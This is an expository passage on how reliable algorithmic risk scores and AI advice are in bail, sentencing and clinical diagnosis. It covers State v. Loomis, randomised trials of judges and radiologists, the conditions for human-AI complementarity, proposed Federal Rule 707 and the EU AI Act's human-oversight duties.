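The two findings also differ in content, because a guilty verdict states that the defendant did something, while a judge who sets bail has to estimate how likely he is to offend. She could have excellent evidence that the risk is 30%, even though 30% is far too low to support a finding that he will offend. Convicting him because of a score would punish him for what similar people did, whereas bail conditions based on one are meant to prevent harm.

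The argument from incentives still has some force, depending on what goes into the score. A defendant can lower a score based on missed court dates by turning up, but he can do little about one based on his neighbourhood or his age at first arrest. If he stays in jail because of such a score, even an accurate one, he has suffered for something that obeying the law would not have changed.

### State v. Loomis

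The best-known American ruling on risk scores is *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool, which rated him at high risk of reoffending. The trial judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

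Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. The company that made COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret, so he couldn't challenge the tool's accuracy. He also said he had a right to an individualised sentence, not one based on a group, and that the tool shouldn't have taken his sex into account.

The court rejected his appeal because the trial judge had other, independent reasons for the sentence and the scores had not been decisive. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS when deciding whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and on what conditions. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They must also explain what other factors support the sentence. Any pre-sentence report containing the scores has to carry five warnings:

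1. The company does not disclose how it weighs the factors or calculates the scores.
2. The scores use group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
3. The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had validated it for Wisconsin.
4. Some studies suggest that it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
5. Its makers designed it to help prison authorities with decisions after sentencing.

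According to Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, the justices also cautioned that a judge who doesn't fully understand the tool's limits could violate due process in a future case. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote separately that judges who consider such a tool must give a meaningful explanation of their reasoning on the record.

As the warning about group data implies, the scores can't show that Loomis himself will reoffend. But a well-calibrated score is still evidence about him, just as a tumour's risk score is evidence about one patient. The lack of local validation was a more serious problem, because it meant a Wisconsin judge couldn't know what rate of reoffending a "high" score corresponded to. The warnings also give no guidance on how much to discount the score.

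The requirement for independent reasons also makes it hard to see what the score can contribute to a sentence. If the judge would have given a different sentence without it, the score was decisive, which the court did not allow. The ruling works better for conditions of supervision, where a judge may openly let the score change the decision.

### Judging the judges

To find out whether scores improve decisions, researchers need to know when a decision was wrong. But nobody learns how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. This selective-outcomes problem affects algorithms too, because developers train them on the people judges chose to release. For example, a judge might release young men with long records only when their families come to court to support them. An algorithm without data on families would then underestimate the risk of releasing other young men with similar records.

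*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) offers a partial solution that uses the differences in how lenient judges are. In an invented example, two judges get similar defendants because the court assigns cases more or less at random. The lenient judge releases 90 of every 100, and 18 of them fail to appear in court. The strict judge releases 80, and 16 fail to appear. Researchers can take the lenient judge's 90 and have an algorithm choose 10 more to detain. If 6 of those 10 had failed to appear, then only 12 of the remaining 80 did, compared with 16 for the strict judge. In this example the algorithm was better at choosing whom to detain, and the comparison used only defendants whose outcomes were known.

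The method can't test whether an algorithm would be right to release someone whom every judge detained, so Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate how such defendants would have behaved. One of their simulations, using data on about 758,000 New York defendants, suggested that an algorithm could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more failures to appear. These figures assume that judges would follow the algorithm.

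### A randomised trial of a risk score

Judges can ignore a score, so its effect has to be measured in a courtroom. Imai and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe what they believe was the first randomised trial to do this. In randomly selected cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge making the first release decision received scores and a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment. The assessment uses a defendant's age and record to estimate the risks that they will fail to appear in court and that they will commit a new crime. In the other cases, the judge decided without the assessment.

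Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, use the randomisation to get round the selective-outcomes problem. They call a decision correct if the judge imposes cash bail on someone who would otherwise have misbehaved, or releases without it someone who wouldn't have. Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each group, again with invented numbers:

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
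|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail, then misbehaved | 140 | 150 |
| Released without cash bail, behaved well | 560 | 570 |
| Given cash bail | 300 | 280 |

Nobody knows how many of the people given cash bail didn't need it. But because chance decided who was in which group, both groups should contain about the same number of such people overall. If the judge with the score released 10 more people who behaved well, she must have imposed unnecessary bail on 10 fewer. The change in the number of mistakes is therefore

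extra releases that ended in misbehaviour − extra releases that ended well

which is 10 − 10 = 0 here. This reasoning assumes that showing the judge a score affects defendants only through her decision.

In the actual trial, which covered about 1,900 cases, the score did not improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions about cash bail. Replacing the judge with the score or with a language model made the decisions less accurate. These comparisons are harder to make, because the score alone would have released some people whom the judge required to post cash bail, and the data can't show how they would have behaved if released. The result also comes from a simple score and a very small number of decision-makers, so it doesn't show that judges are generally more accurate than algorithms.

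### When judges override

Judges do less well in studies that cover many of them. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines bail decisions in a city where judges received an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. The data begin in October 2016, according to the NBER's summary of the work, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. The researchers compared the results of each judge's decisions with those the algorithm would have achieved, using methods that allow for the missing outcomes of detained defendants.

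90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done when they overrode it, and most did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. There was some evidence that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and overreacted less to striking events.

A ban on overrides would therefore improve most judges' decisions but worsen those of the best judges. A court could do better by measuring how well each judge's overrides turn out, as a hospital could with its doctors. It would need the researchers' methods, because a simple count of releases that went wrong would make every decision to detain look like a success.

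These findings partly conflict with the Wisconsin trial, where the judge was more accurate than the score. The studies used different algorithms and measured different things. Kleinberg and colleagues held the number of releases fixed and asked who should be released, while the trial's measure also penalises a score for recommending cash bail too often. An algorithm can rank defendants well and still have a bad threshold for recommending cash bail. Judges may also have aims that none of the studies measured, such as keeping a parent at home.

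Judges may follow a recommendation more because it protects them from blame than because it is good evidence. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision. If a released defendant commits a serious crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can put some of the blame on it.

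Elections can also put pressure on judges to follow a machine's recommendation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and rates of misconduct hardly changed. Presumably the evidence in their cases was no stronger before the vote than at other times.

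*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, concludes that these tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far, and that much is still unknown about how judges respond to them.

### Proposed Rule 707

Trials have stricter rules of evidence than sentencing hearings, but American federal courts have no specific rule for AI output. If an expert witness relies on an AI system, Rule 702 requires the side calling her to show that her methods are reliable. That requirement doesn't apply when there is no expert witness. For example, a police officer who has no idea how facial recognition software works might press a button and report a match.

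The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. Under its revised draft of May 2026, a party offering AI output without an expert witness would have to show that the output:

- will help the judge or jury;
- is based on sufficient facts or data;
- comes from reliable principles and methods;
- reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

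The party would ordinarily need an expert to establish this before trial, though in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party would also have to notify the other side. In its explanatory note, the committee tells courts to ask whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it. The opposing side should also receive enough information about how the system works.

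According to the note, a court should usually find that a method has not been shown to be reliable if nobody can explain how the system reached its result. But an expert can overcome this by explaining how developers trained the system and presenting validation studies with a low error rate. This position is close to computational reliabilism, but it puts an extra burden on whoever wants to use an opaque system.

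The rule is a long way from taking effect. The committee published a first version for comment in August 2025, and many commentators objected that its term "machine-generated" was too broad. In May 2026 the committee decided not to go ahead for now. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest date the rule could take effect more than three years away. The committee heard from experts on 15 October, and Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), a law firm's account, reports that they struggled to distinguish "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software. By 3 November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that officials were slowly moving towards shelving the project.

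Even if Rule 707 were adopted, it would do little for someone in Loomis's position. The federal rules of evidence don't bind state courts, and in federal court only the rules on privilege apply to bail and sentencing hearings, where judges most often see risk scores.

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor, proposes a different solution in an article that Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) summarises. Witnesses generally can't repeat in court what another person told them, because that is hearsay. Bellin would extend the definition to statements by AI, so that a police officer couldn't simply testify that ChatGPT had identified the defendant as the culprit. Some AI statements would still be admissible under the existing exceptions to the hearsay rule. The committee had thought the rule a poor fit, because the rule's remedy is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination,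 and no one can cross-examine an AI system. To accept Bellin's approach, people need only believe that the exceptions would sort good AI evidence from bad, not that AI output is testimony.

### Using a score and challenging it

A judge setting bail could reasonably treat a locally validated risk score as her starting estimate of the outcome it predicts. She has to check what that outcome is, since the risk of arrest for any offence is different from the risk of violence. She shouldn't use the score as evidence that the defendant committed the crime he is charged with.

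A judge also has to avoid counting a defendant's record twice. Suppose a score puts the risk that he will miss his next hearing at 40%, partly because he missed two earlier ones. If she then notices those absences in his file and raises her estimate to 60%, she has counted them twice. But if she learns that he missed both hearings because he was in hospital, she has a good reason to lower the estimate, because the score doesn't account for why he was absent.

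The score still doesn't determine what she should do. If she detained 100 defendants who each had an accurate 40% risk score for missing court, she would hold 60 people who would have come. Whether that is acceptable depends on the law and on how serious the harms are. A reminder or supervision might reduce the risk enough without detention. She should choose among these options herself and explain on the record how much the score affected her decision.

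The defence can't cross-examine a score to find out why it is high, whether it takes the hospital stay into account, or whether it would change if the defendant had moved to another town. A lawyer can put some of these questions to people. She can also check the inputs against the defendant's record, question the developers about their training data, and call an expert to criticise the validation study. The advisory committee suggests a party might also discredit AI output by showing that the system had produced inconsistent results.

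With access to the software, she could also run it again with one input changed, such as his age or address. This would reveal more about the score than many witnesses would admit about their own reasons under questioning. But she would need the developer's cooperation or a court order. Loomis could check the answers that went into his scores, but he couldn't find out how much each one counted. The advocacy group LCJ asks in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* whether anyone can meaningfully test AI evidence at trial if no expert is there to answer for it. An expert could explain the method and its error rate, but if the expert couldn't see the weights either, the defence still couldn't find out whether a mistake in them had raised this defendant's score.

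## How reliable people and models are together

A judge decides a defendant's case after seeing a risk score, and a patient gets one diagnosis from a clinician who has used a model. To know how far to trust that diagnosis, the patient needs to know how often the clinician is right when using the model. The patient can't work this out from how accurate each is alone, because the two together can be more accurate than both or less accurate than both.

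Researchers judge a person and a model working together by two standards. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls the first human augmentation, which means that the person does better with the model than without it. The second is complementarity, which the paper calls synergy, and it requires the pair to be more accurate than either the person or the model alone. Suppose a clinician is right about 80% of patients by herself and 85% with the help of a model that is right about 90%. This is augmentation but not synergy, because the model alone would have made fewer mistakes than the pair.

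### When the pair beats both its members

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) work out the exact condition for complementarity in yes/no decisions. If a clinician keeps the shared answer whenever she and the model agree, complementarity depends entirely on how she settles their disagreements.

In the earlier example with unrelated errors, the clinician and the model disagreed about 188 of 1,000 patients. She was right about 89 of them and the model about 99. Suppose she now sees the model's output and makes a final decision about each one:

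| | Clinician had been right | Model was right |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps her own verdict | 80 | 60 |
| She switches to the model's verdict | 9 | 39 |

She corrects 80 of the model's mistakes and overrules 60 of its right answers when she keeps her own verdict, so the pair judges 20 more patients correctly than the model does alone. She corrects 39 of her own mistakes and gives up 9 right answers when she switches to the model's verdict, so the pair judges 30 more patients correctly than she does alone. Both calculations put the pair's accuracy at 92%, compared with 90% for the model and 89% for her.

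So if she always keeps shared verdicts, the pair achieves complementarity exactly when two things are true:

- when she keeps her own verdict against the model's, she is right more often than wrong;
- when she switches to the model's verdict, she is right more often than wrong.

If either the person or the model is more accurate alone, the pair only needs to be compared with that one, because a pair that beats the better party also beats the worse one. For the pair to beat a more accurate model, the clinician's overrides must be right more than half the time, the same threshold the junior doctor faced earlier.

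A clinician can be very good at rejecting the model's mistakes and still fail this test. Suppose she again keeps 80 of her 89 right verdicts but also keeps 85 of her 99 wrong ones. The pair's accuracy is then 89.5%, slightly below the model's.

The result follows from counting cases, so it doesn't depend on errors being unrelated or on how people think. For the same reason, it doesn't show how to get clinicians to meet the condition. It also treats all mistakes as equally harmful.

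People sometimes abandon a verdict that the model shares, and Campagner and colleagues give a more general condition that allows for this:

gain over the model = right overrides − wrong overrides + shared errors corrected − shared right verdicts abandoned

The gain over the clinician is calculated the same way, using right and wrong switches instead of overrides. The pair achieves complementarity when both gains are above zero.

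### Seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to data from seven studies. In each, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI system's advice and then made a final decision. The last two columns count the cases in which the clinician and the AI had disagreed.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Kept own verdict: right / wrong | Switched to AI's: right / wrong |
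|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee injuries on MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 |
| Risk of bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 |
| Spinal fractures on X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 |
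| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 |

In the last three studies, the pairs were more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. In the first four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and the pair's accuracy fell between the two. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI can discourage people from correcting it.

The counts suggest instead that clinicians in those four studies lowered the pair's accuracy by deferring to the AI too little. They kept their answer about 85% to 91% of the time when they were initially right and the AI was wrong, but switched to the AI's answer only 16% to 41% of the time when it was right and they were initially wrong.

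The clinicians' starting accuracy also matters. In all three successful studies they were already slightly better than the AI, so any improvement made them more accurate with the AI than either was alone. The clinicians who read heart tracings gained about 7 percentage points from the AI, more than those in either of the successful endoscopy studies. They were still less accurate than the AI alone, because it had started 11 points ahead. Complementarity is therefore a poor measure of how well people use advice.

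Some of the gains may have come from people taking a second look rather than from the AI's advice. In the colitis study, clinicians corrected 52 errors that the AI had also made and abandoned 15 correct verdicts that it had also reached. That net gain of 37 is more than half of their overall improvement of 70 cases. The comparison has no group that took a second look without the AI. The largest gain, for spinal X-rays, comes from the smallest study, with 288 judgements. Five of the studies, including all four in which the pair fell short, used a simulated AI, which may not make the same kinds of mistake as a real one.

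### Complementarity as a sign of reliability

*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) extends computational reliabilism from the model alone to the person and model as a pair. On this account, a patient is justified in accepting a diagnosis from a clinician and a model if their way of working together is reliable, including who judges first and how disagreements are handled. A model that is unreliable alone can be part of a reliable pair if the clinician checks its output well.

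They treat a history of complementarity, in which the person and model together outperform either alone, as one sign that the pair is reliable. Other signs include validation under the conditions of use, staff training, and monitoring after software updates. Complementarity isn't necessary for reliability, because a clinician who always follows a perfect model is perfectly reliable without improving on it. It also isn't sufficient, because a pair that is right 58% of the time outperforms members who are right 52% and 55% of the time, but patients shouldn't rely on it.

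The claim needs narrowing further, because establishing complementarity requires comparing the pair's accuracy with each member's, and a patient who knows the pair's accuracy already has most of what she needs to judge the diagnosis. Suppose a hospital's pairs are right about 92% of patients like her. Learning that the clinicians alone are right about 89% and the model alone about 90% gives her no further reason to believe the diagnosis. If the model alone were right about 95%, the pair's diagnosis would be just as likely to be right, though she might ask why the hospital involved a clinician.

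Complementarity is better evidence for the hospital, which has to choose between using the clinician and the model together and using one of them alone. It might also reassure the patient if it showed that the two would keep catching each other's mistakes when conditions changed. But a pair that depends on both could equally get worse when either one changes, so the hospital would have to test which happens.

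Ferrario and colleagues also object that complementarity ignores the size of the gain and its cost. In one of their examples, a forensic examiner and a speaker-recognition tool are both very accurate at comparing voices. Using them together brings a small gain, but each extra check delays investigations and adds to the courts' backlog. They propose subtracting the cost:

net gain = reduction in errors − *λ* × cost

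Here *λ* is the smallest reduction in errors that an institution thinks worth one unit of cost. Suppose the pair makes 20 fewer errors per 1,000 patients than the better of the two would alone, and this takes 50 extra hours of clinicians' time. If the hospital wants at least one error avoided for every two hours, *λ* is 0.5 and the net gain is 20 − (0.5 × 50) = −5, so the hospital would do better to spend those hours elsewhere.

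### Experiments before 2024

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people did better with AI than without it, by 0.64 standard deviations. But people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

The pairs lost most when the AI was the better party, falling 0.54 standard deviations short of it. When the people were better, the pairs beat both by 0.46. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task may also be better at judging when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment that used the same design for three tasks, including these two:

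| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Their explanation fits the bird results, where advice removed nearly half of people's mistakes, compared with about a third for the reviews. But accuracy rose by 14 points for the reviews and only 9 for the birds. People judging reviews had to gain more than 18 points to beat the AI, while those identifying birds only had to improve on their own accuracy. As in the clinical studies, the initial gap between people's accuracy and the AI's may explain much of the pattern.

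The type of task mattered too. Pairs lost 0.27 standard deviations when they chose among fixed options and gained 0.19 when they created something, such as text or an image, though that gain could be due to chance. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the task between person and AI in advance, and their average gain was too uncertain to show a benefit.

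The experiments predate today's language models, so they are now mostly a historical record. The results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular hospital.

### Trials with image models

More recent trials have tested AI systems in ordinary medical care. The largest randomised one is MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published its final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In one, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms without AI. In the other, AI software assigned each woman's mammograms to either one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

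| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are diagnosed between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last one. The trial's main aim was to rule out an increase of 20% or more in these cancers, and it did. The small fall could be due to chance. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

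These are good results, but the rise in sensitivity is hard to interpret. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the remaining extra cancers might have surfaced later, and some might never have caused harm. Finding either kind raises sensitivity, which is the share of known cancers that screening finds. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

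MASAI also can't establish complementarity, because no group had its mammograms read by AI alone. The ScreenTrustCAD trial comes closer, with Ciurescu and colleagues reporting that one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, while AI alone found 2% fewer, though both differences could be due to chance. A pair that follows up every case that either member flags will tend to find more cancers than one member alone, so these figures don't show that the pair is more accurate.

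Studies in other countries had similar results. In South Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women without significantly changing the recall rate. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes a study of 463,094 women in Germany, in which detection was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. That study wasn't randomised, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap.

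### Trials with language models

Results with language models are less consistent. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the 2024 trial of GPT-4 mentioned at the start. Researchers gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases, and randomly assigned some of them access to the model. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with access and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

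The model improved the physicians' work little, if at all, and physicians using it did far worse than the model alone. But written cases favour the model, because someone has already asked the patient the right questions and recorded the answers, which a physician in a clinic has to do herself. GPT-4 is also an old model now.

Sánchez calls this the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning, but later work has examined closely related tasks. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient-care tasks, and other work suggesting larger benefits when physicians are trained to use AI. The 46 physicians described earlier also became more accurate with a language model's help. Whether physicians gain from a language model therefore seems to depend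 on the task and on how they use it.

### Relying too much and too little

Warning doctors about automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice from a model misled physicians despite their training in AI literacy. In experiments, people reading mammograms became much less accurate when the AI was wrong.

The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a model's advice that would improve their decisions. *Algorithm aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. But *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that laypeople often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. Experienced professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, which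 made them less accurate.

People who reject a model's advice aren't always averse to machines, since people also give too little weight to advice from other people. The clinicians in the seven studies may simply have preferred their own first answers. ScreenTrustCAD is better evidence that people treat advice from machines differently, because radiologists there acted far more often on a flag raised only by a colleague than on one raised only by the software.

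Reducing automation bias can make a pair worse if people also start rejecting good advice. In the colorectal study, doctors gave up 36% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, the highest share of the seven. But they accepted 77% of its corrections, and the pair achieved complementarity. The radiologists who read knee scans gave up 9% of their right answers but accepted only 16% of the AI's corrections.

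Developers often add explanations to help people tell good advice from bad. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians gave a diagnosis, saw a language model's answer and then saw its reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, the physicians' own answers often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce this effect. The estimates are too imprecise to show the size of the effect.

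An explanation helps people spot a wrong answer only if it looks different when the answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives a convincing explanation with 90% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. A convincing explanation then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, so it is almost no evidence that the answer is right. It can still make people more confident, as the citations did for the 46 physicians.

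Campagner and colleagues recommend showing people how reliable the AI is on the kind of case at hand, or suggesting other diagnoses to consider. Genin and Grote mention that highlighting areas of an image may also teach less experienced doctors where to look. This works only if the model highlights the right areas.

### Losing the skill to judge alone

Doctors who use AI regularly may become less accurate without it. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopies performed without AI, in which doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before they began using AI routinely and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload between the two periods could explain some of the fall. It also doesn't show whether the loss lasts.

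If such losses are real, they can make a model look better than it is. Suppose a clinician is right about 89% of patients alone and 92% with a model. After several years of using it, she is right about only 84% alone but still right about 92% with it. The model's measured benefit has grown from 3 points to 8, but patients are no better off, and they are worse off whenever the software is unavailable. A hospital should therefore also compare clinicians' accuracy with the model to their accuracy before they began using it.

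The danger may be greater for trainees, who have less skill to fall back on. Genin and Grote worry that junior clinicians who rely on AI may never develop the judgement of their seniors. The people using a hospital's AI system might then be less experienced than those in its trials, and the trial results would no longer apply.

### What randomised trials can show

A randomised trial measures the average effect of giving clinicians a particular system under particular conditions. Random assignment makes the two groups of patients similar at the start, but Genin and Grote argue that trials of AI can still go wrong later, often because of the doctors.

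Many early trials had large numbers of patients but only four to eight clinicians. If three senior and three junior doctors are randomly split into two groups of three, one using AI and one not, all three seniors will end up in the same group one time in ten. Genin and Grote would instead randomise each doctor's patients, so that she treats some with AI and some without, and her results can be compared with her own. But if using AI weakens her unaided judgement, she will do worse with the patients she treats without it, and the trial will exaggerate the benefit of AI.

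Doctors may also try harder when they feel they are competing with a machine. In one colonoscopy trial, researchers tried to hide who had real AI support by giving the other doctors false alerts, for example about bubbles and faeces. Genin and Grote object that this compared AI support with deliberate distraction, which would make the AI look more useful than it was. They suggest that a person in another room could produce the alerts for the second group. The doctors wouldn't know whether their alerts came from the AI or a person. But the trial would then compare the AI with human help, so it would need a third group without help to show whether the AI was better than nothing.

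Short trials mostly show how doctors behave while a system is new. Doctors may be unusually careful at first and later learn to ignore the system or follow it without thinking. Genin and Grote recommend trials longer than a few weeks, but loss of skill may take much longer to appear.

Excluding some patients can also distort a trial's results. When Google Health introduced an eye-screening system in 11 clinics in Thailand, the system rejected more than a fifth of the images because their quality was too low. If this had been a randomised trial, analysing only the accepted images would probably have over-represented clinics with better equipment and richer patients. It is safest to count every patient in the group they were randomly assigned to.

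Even a well-run trial doesn't show why an AI system helped. Genin and Grote want researchers to find out how the system changed decisions. Recording each clinician's first judgement, the model's output and the final decision would help, because researchers could then count how often clinicians ignored good advice or followed bad advice.

The philosopher Alex London has compared opaque models to drugs, which doctors can justifiably prescribe without knowing how they work if trials show that they are effective. Ratti and Zuchowski, in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, accept that the comparison can guide research but argue that it doesn't show the same tests will work for models. Developers update software, whereas a drug's composition stays the same. A model's benefit also depends on how each doctor uses it. A good trial is still strong evidence, but a hospital should check its own results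 after every major update.

### Giving people and models separate jobs

The separation of roles that Rajpurkar and Topol advocate for radiology could avoid many of these problems. *RSNA's Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes the three arrangements they proposed in a 2025 editorial:

- **AI first.** The AI prepares the case, for example by summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the images.
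- **Doctor first.** The radiologist makes the diagnosis, and the AI helps with tasks such as writing the report.
- **Case allocation.** The AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and they share the rest.

A hospital could also switch between having AI read first and having doctors read first. For example, a trauma centre might let AI read chest X-rays first overnight, but have doctors go first when they are teaching trainees.

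Having the doctor make a diagnosis before she sees the AI's output best preserves her independent judgement and gives her practice. If she reads an AI summary first, it can influence her diagnosis even if it doesn't suggest one. For example, if the summary leaves out an earlier operation, a radiologist may misread the scan and have no reason to suspect the summary.

Case allocation saves the most time, and the radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues supports it for people who combine evidence badly. MASAI supports a cautious version, in which software sent about 90% of examinations to one radiologist instead of two, and a person still read every one. If AI cleared patients alone, nobody would look for the cancers it missed. A hospital could have radiologists read a random sample of the cleared scans, which would also help them keep their skills.

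### The legal duty to oversee

European law will limit how far organisations can hand decisions to a machine. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

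The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to begin in August 2026 for some systems and a year later for others. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as helping judges to interpret and apply the law. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, including many medical devices, they will begin on 2 August 2028.

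In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that people can't provide the oversight most of them require. Overseers often fail to notice an algorithm's mistakes and judge poorly when to override it. The policies can then make a faulty algorithm seem safe, and let the agencies and companies behind it shift the blame to the overseer. Green would instead require an agency to show in advance that using the algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works, and to submit its case to public review.

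The clinical studies partly support this objection. In the four studies where the AI was better than the clinicians, clinicians corrected between 29% and 66% of the AI's mistakes in their final decisions. Nearly all of those corrections came from clinicians who had been right before seeing the advice. When the clinician and the AI had both been wrong, the clinician found the right answer in only 9 of 1,082 cases. Clinicians also overrode the AI too often when it was right, which made their final decisions less accurate than the AI's.

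But clinicians improved on the AI in three of the seven studies, so Green's conclusion is too strong if it means that people can never oversee a model well. The evidence supports a narrower criticism of Article 14, that giving a person the power to overrule a system doesn't ensure she will use it well. A person who hasn't judged the case herself is probably especially unlikely to notice a mistake.

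Ferrario and colleagues advise regulators not to make complementarity a legal requirement, because organisations might then pursue small gains in accuracy and neglect everything else that makes a person and a model reliable together. They would rather regulators required monitoring, incident reports and new tests after updates. Regulators could also follow Green's demand for evidence and ask organisations to report how often overrides turn out to be right.

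If those reports showed that overrides were making decisions worse, a hospital could keep the clinician but let her override the model only when she knows a specific fact that it lacks. Other disagreements could go to a second clinician who hasn't seen the model's output. The first clinician could still stop the system if it began to fail, for example after a change of scanner, and she would still have to explain the diagnosis to the patient.
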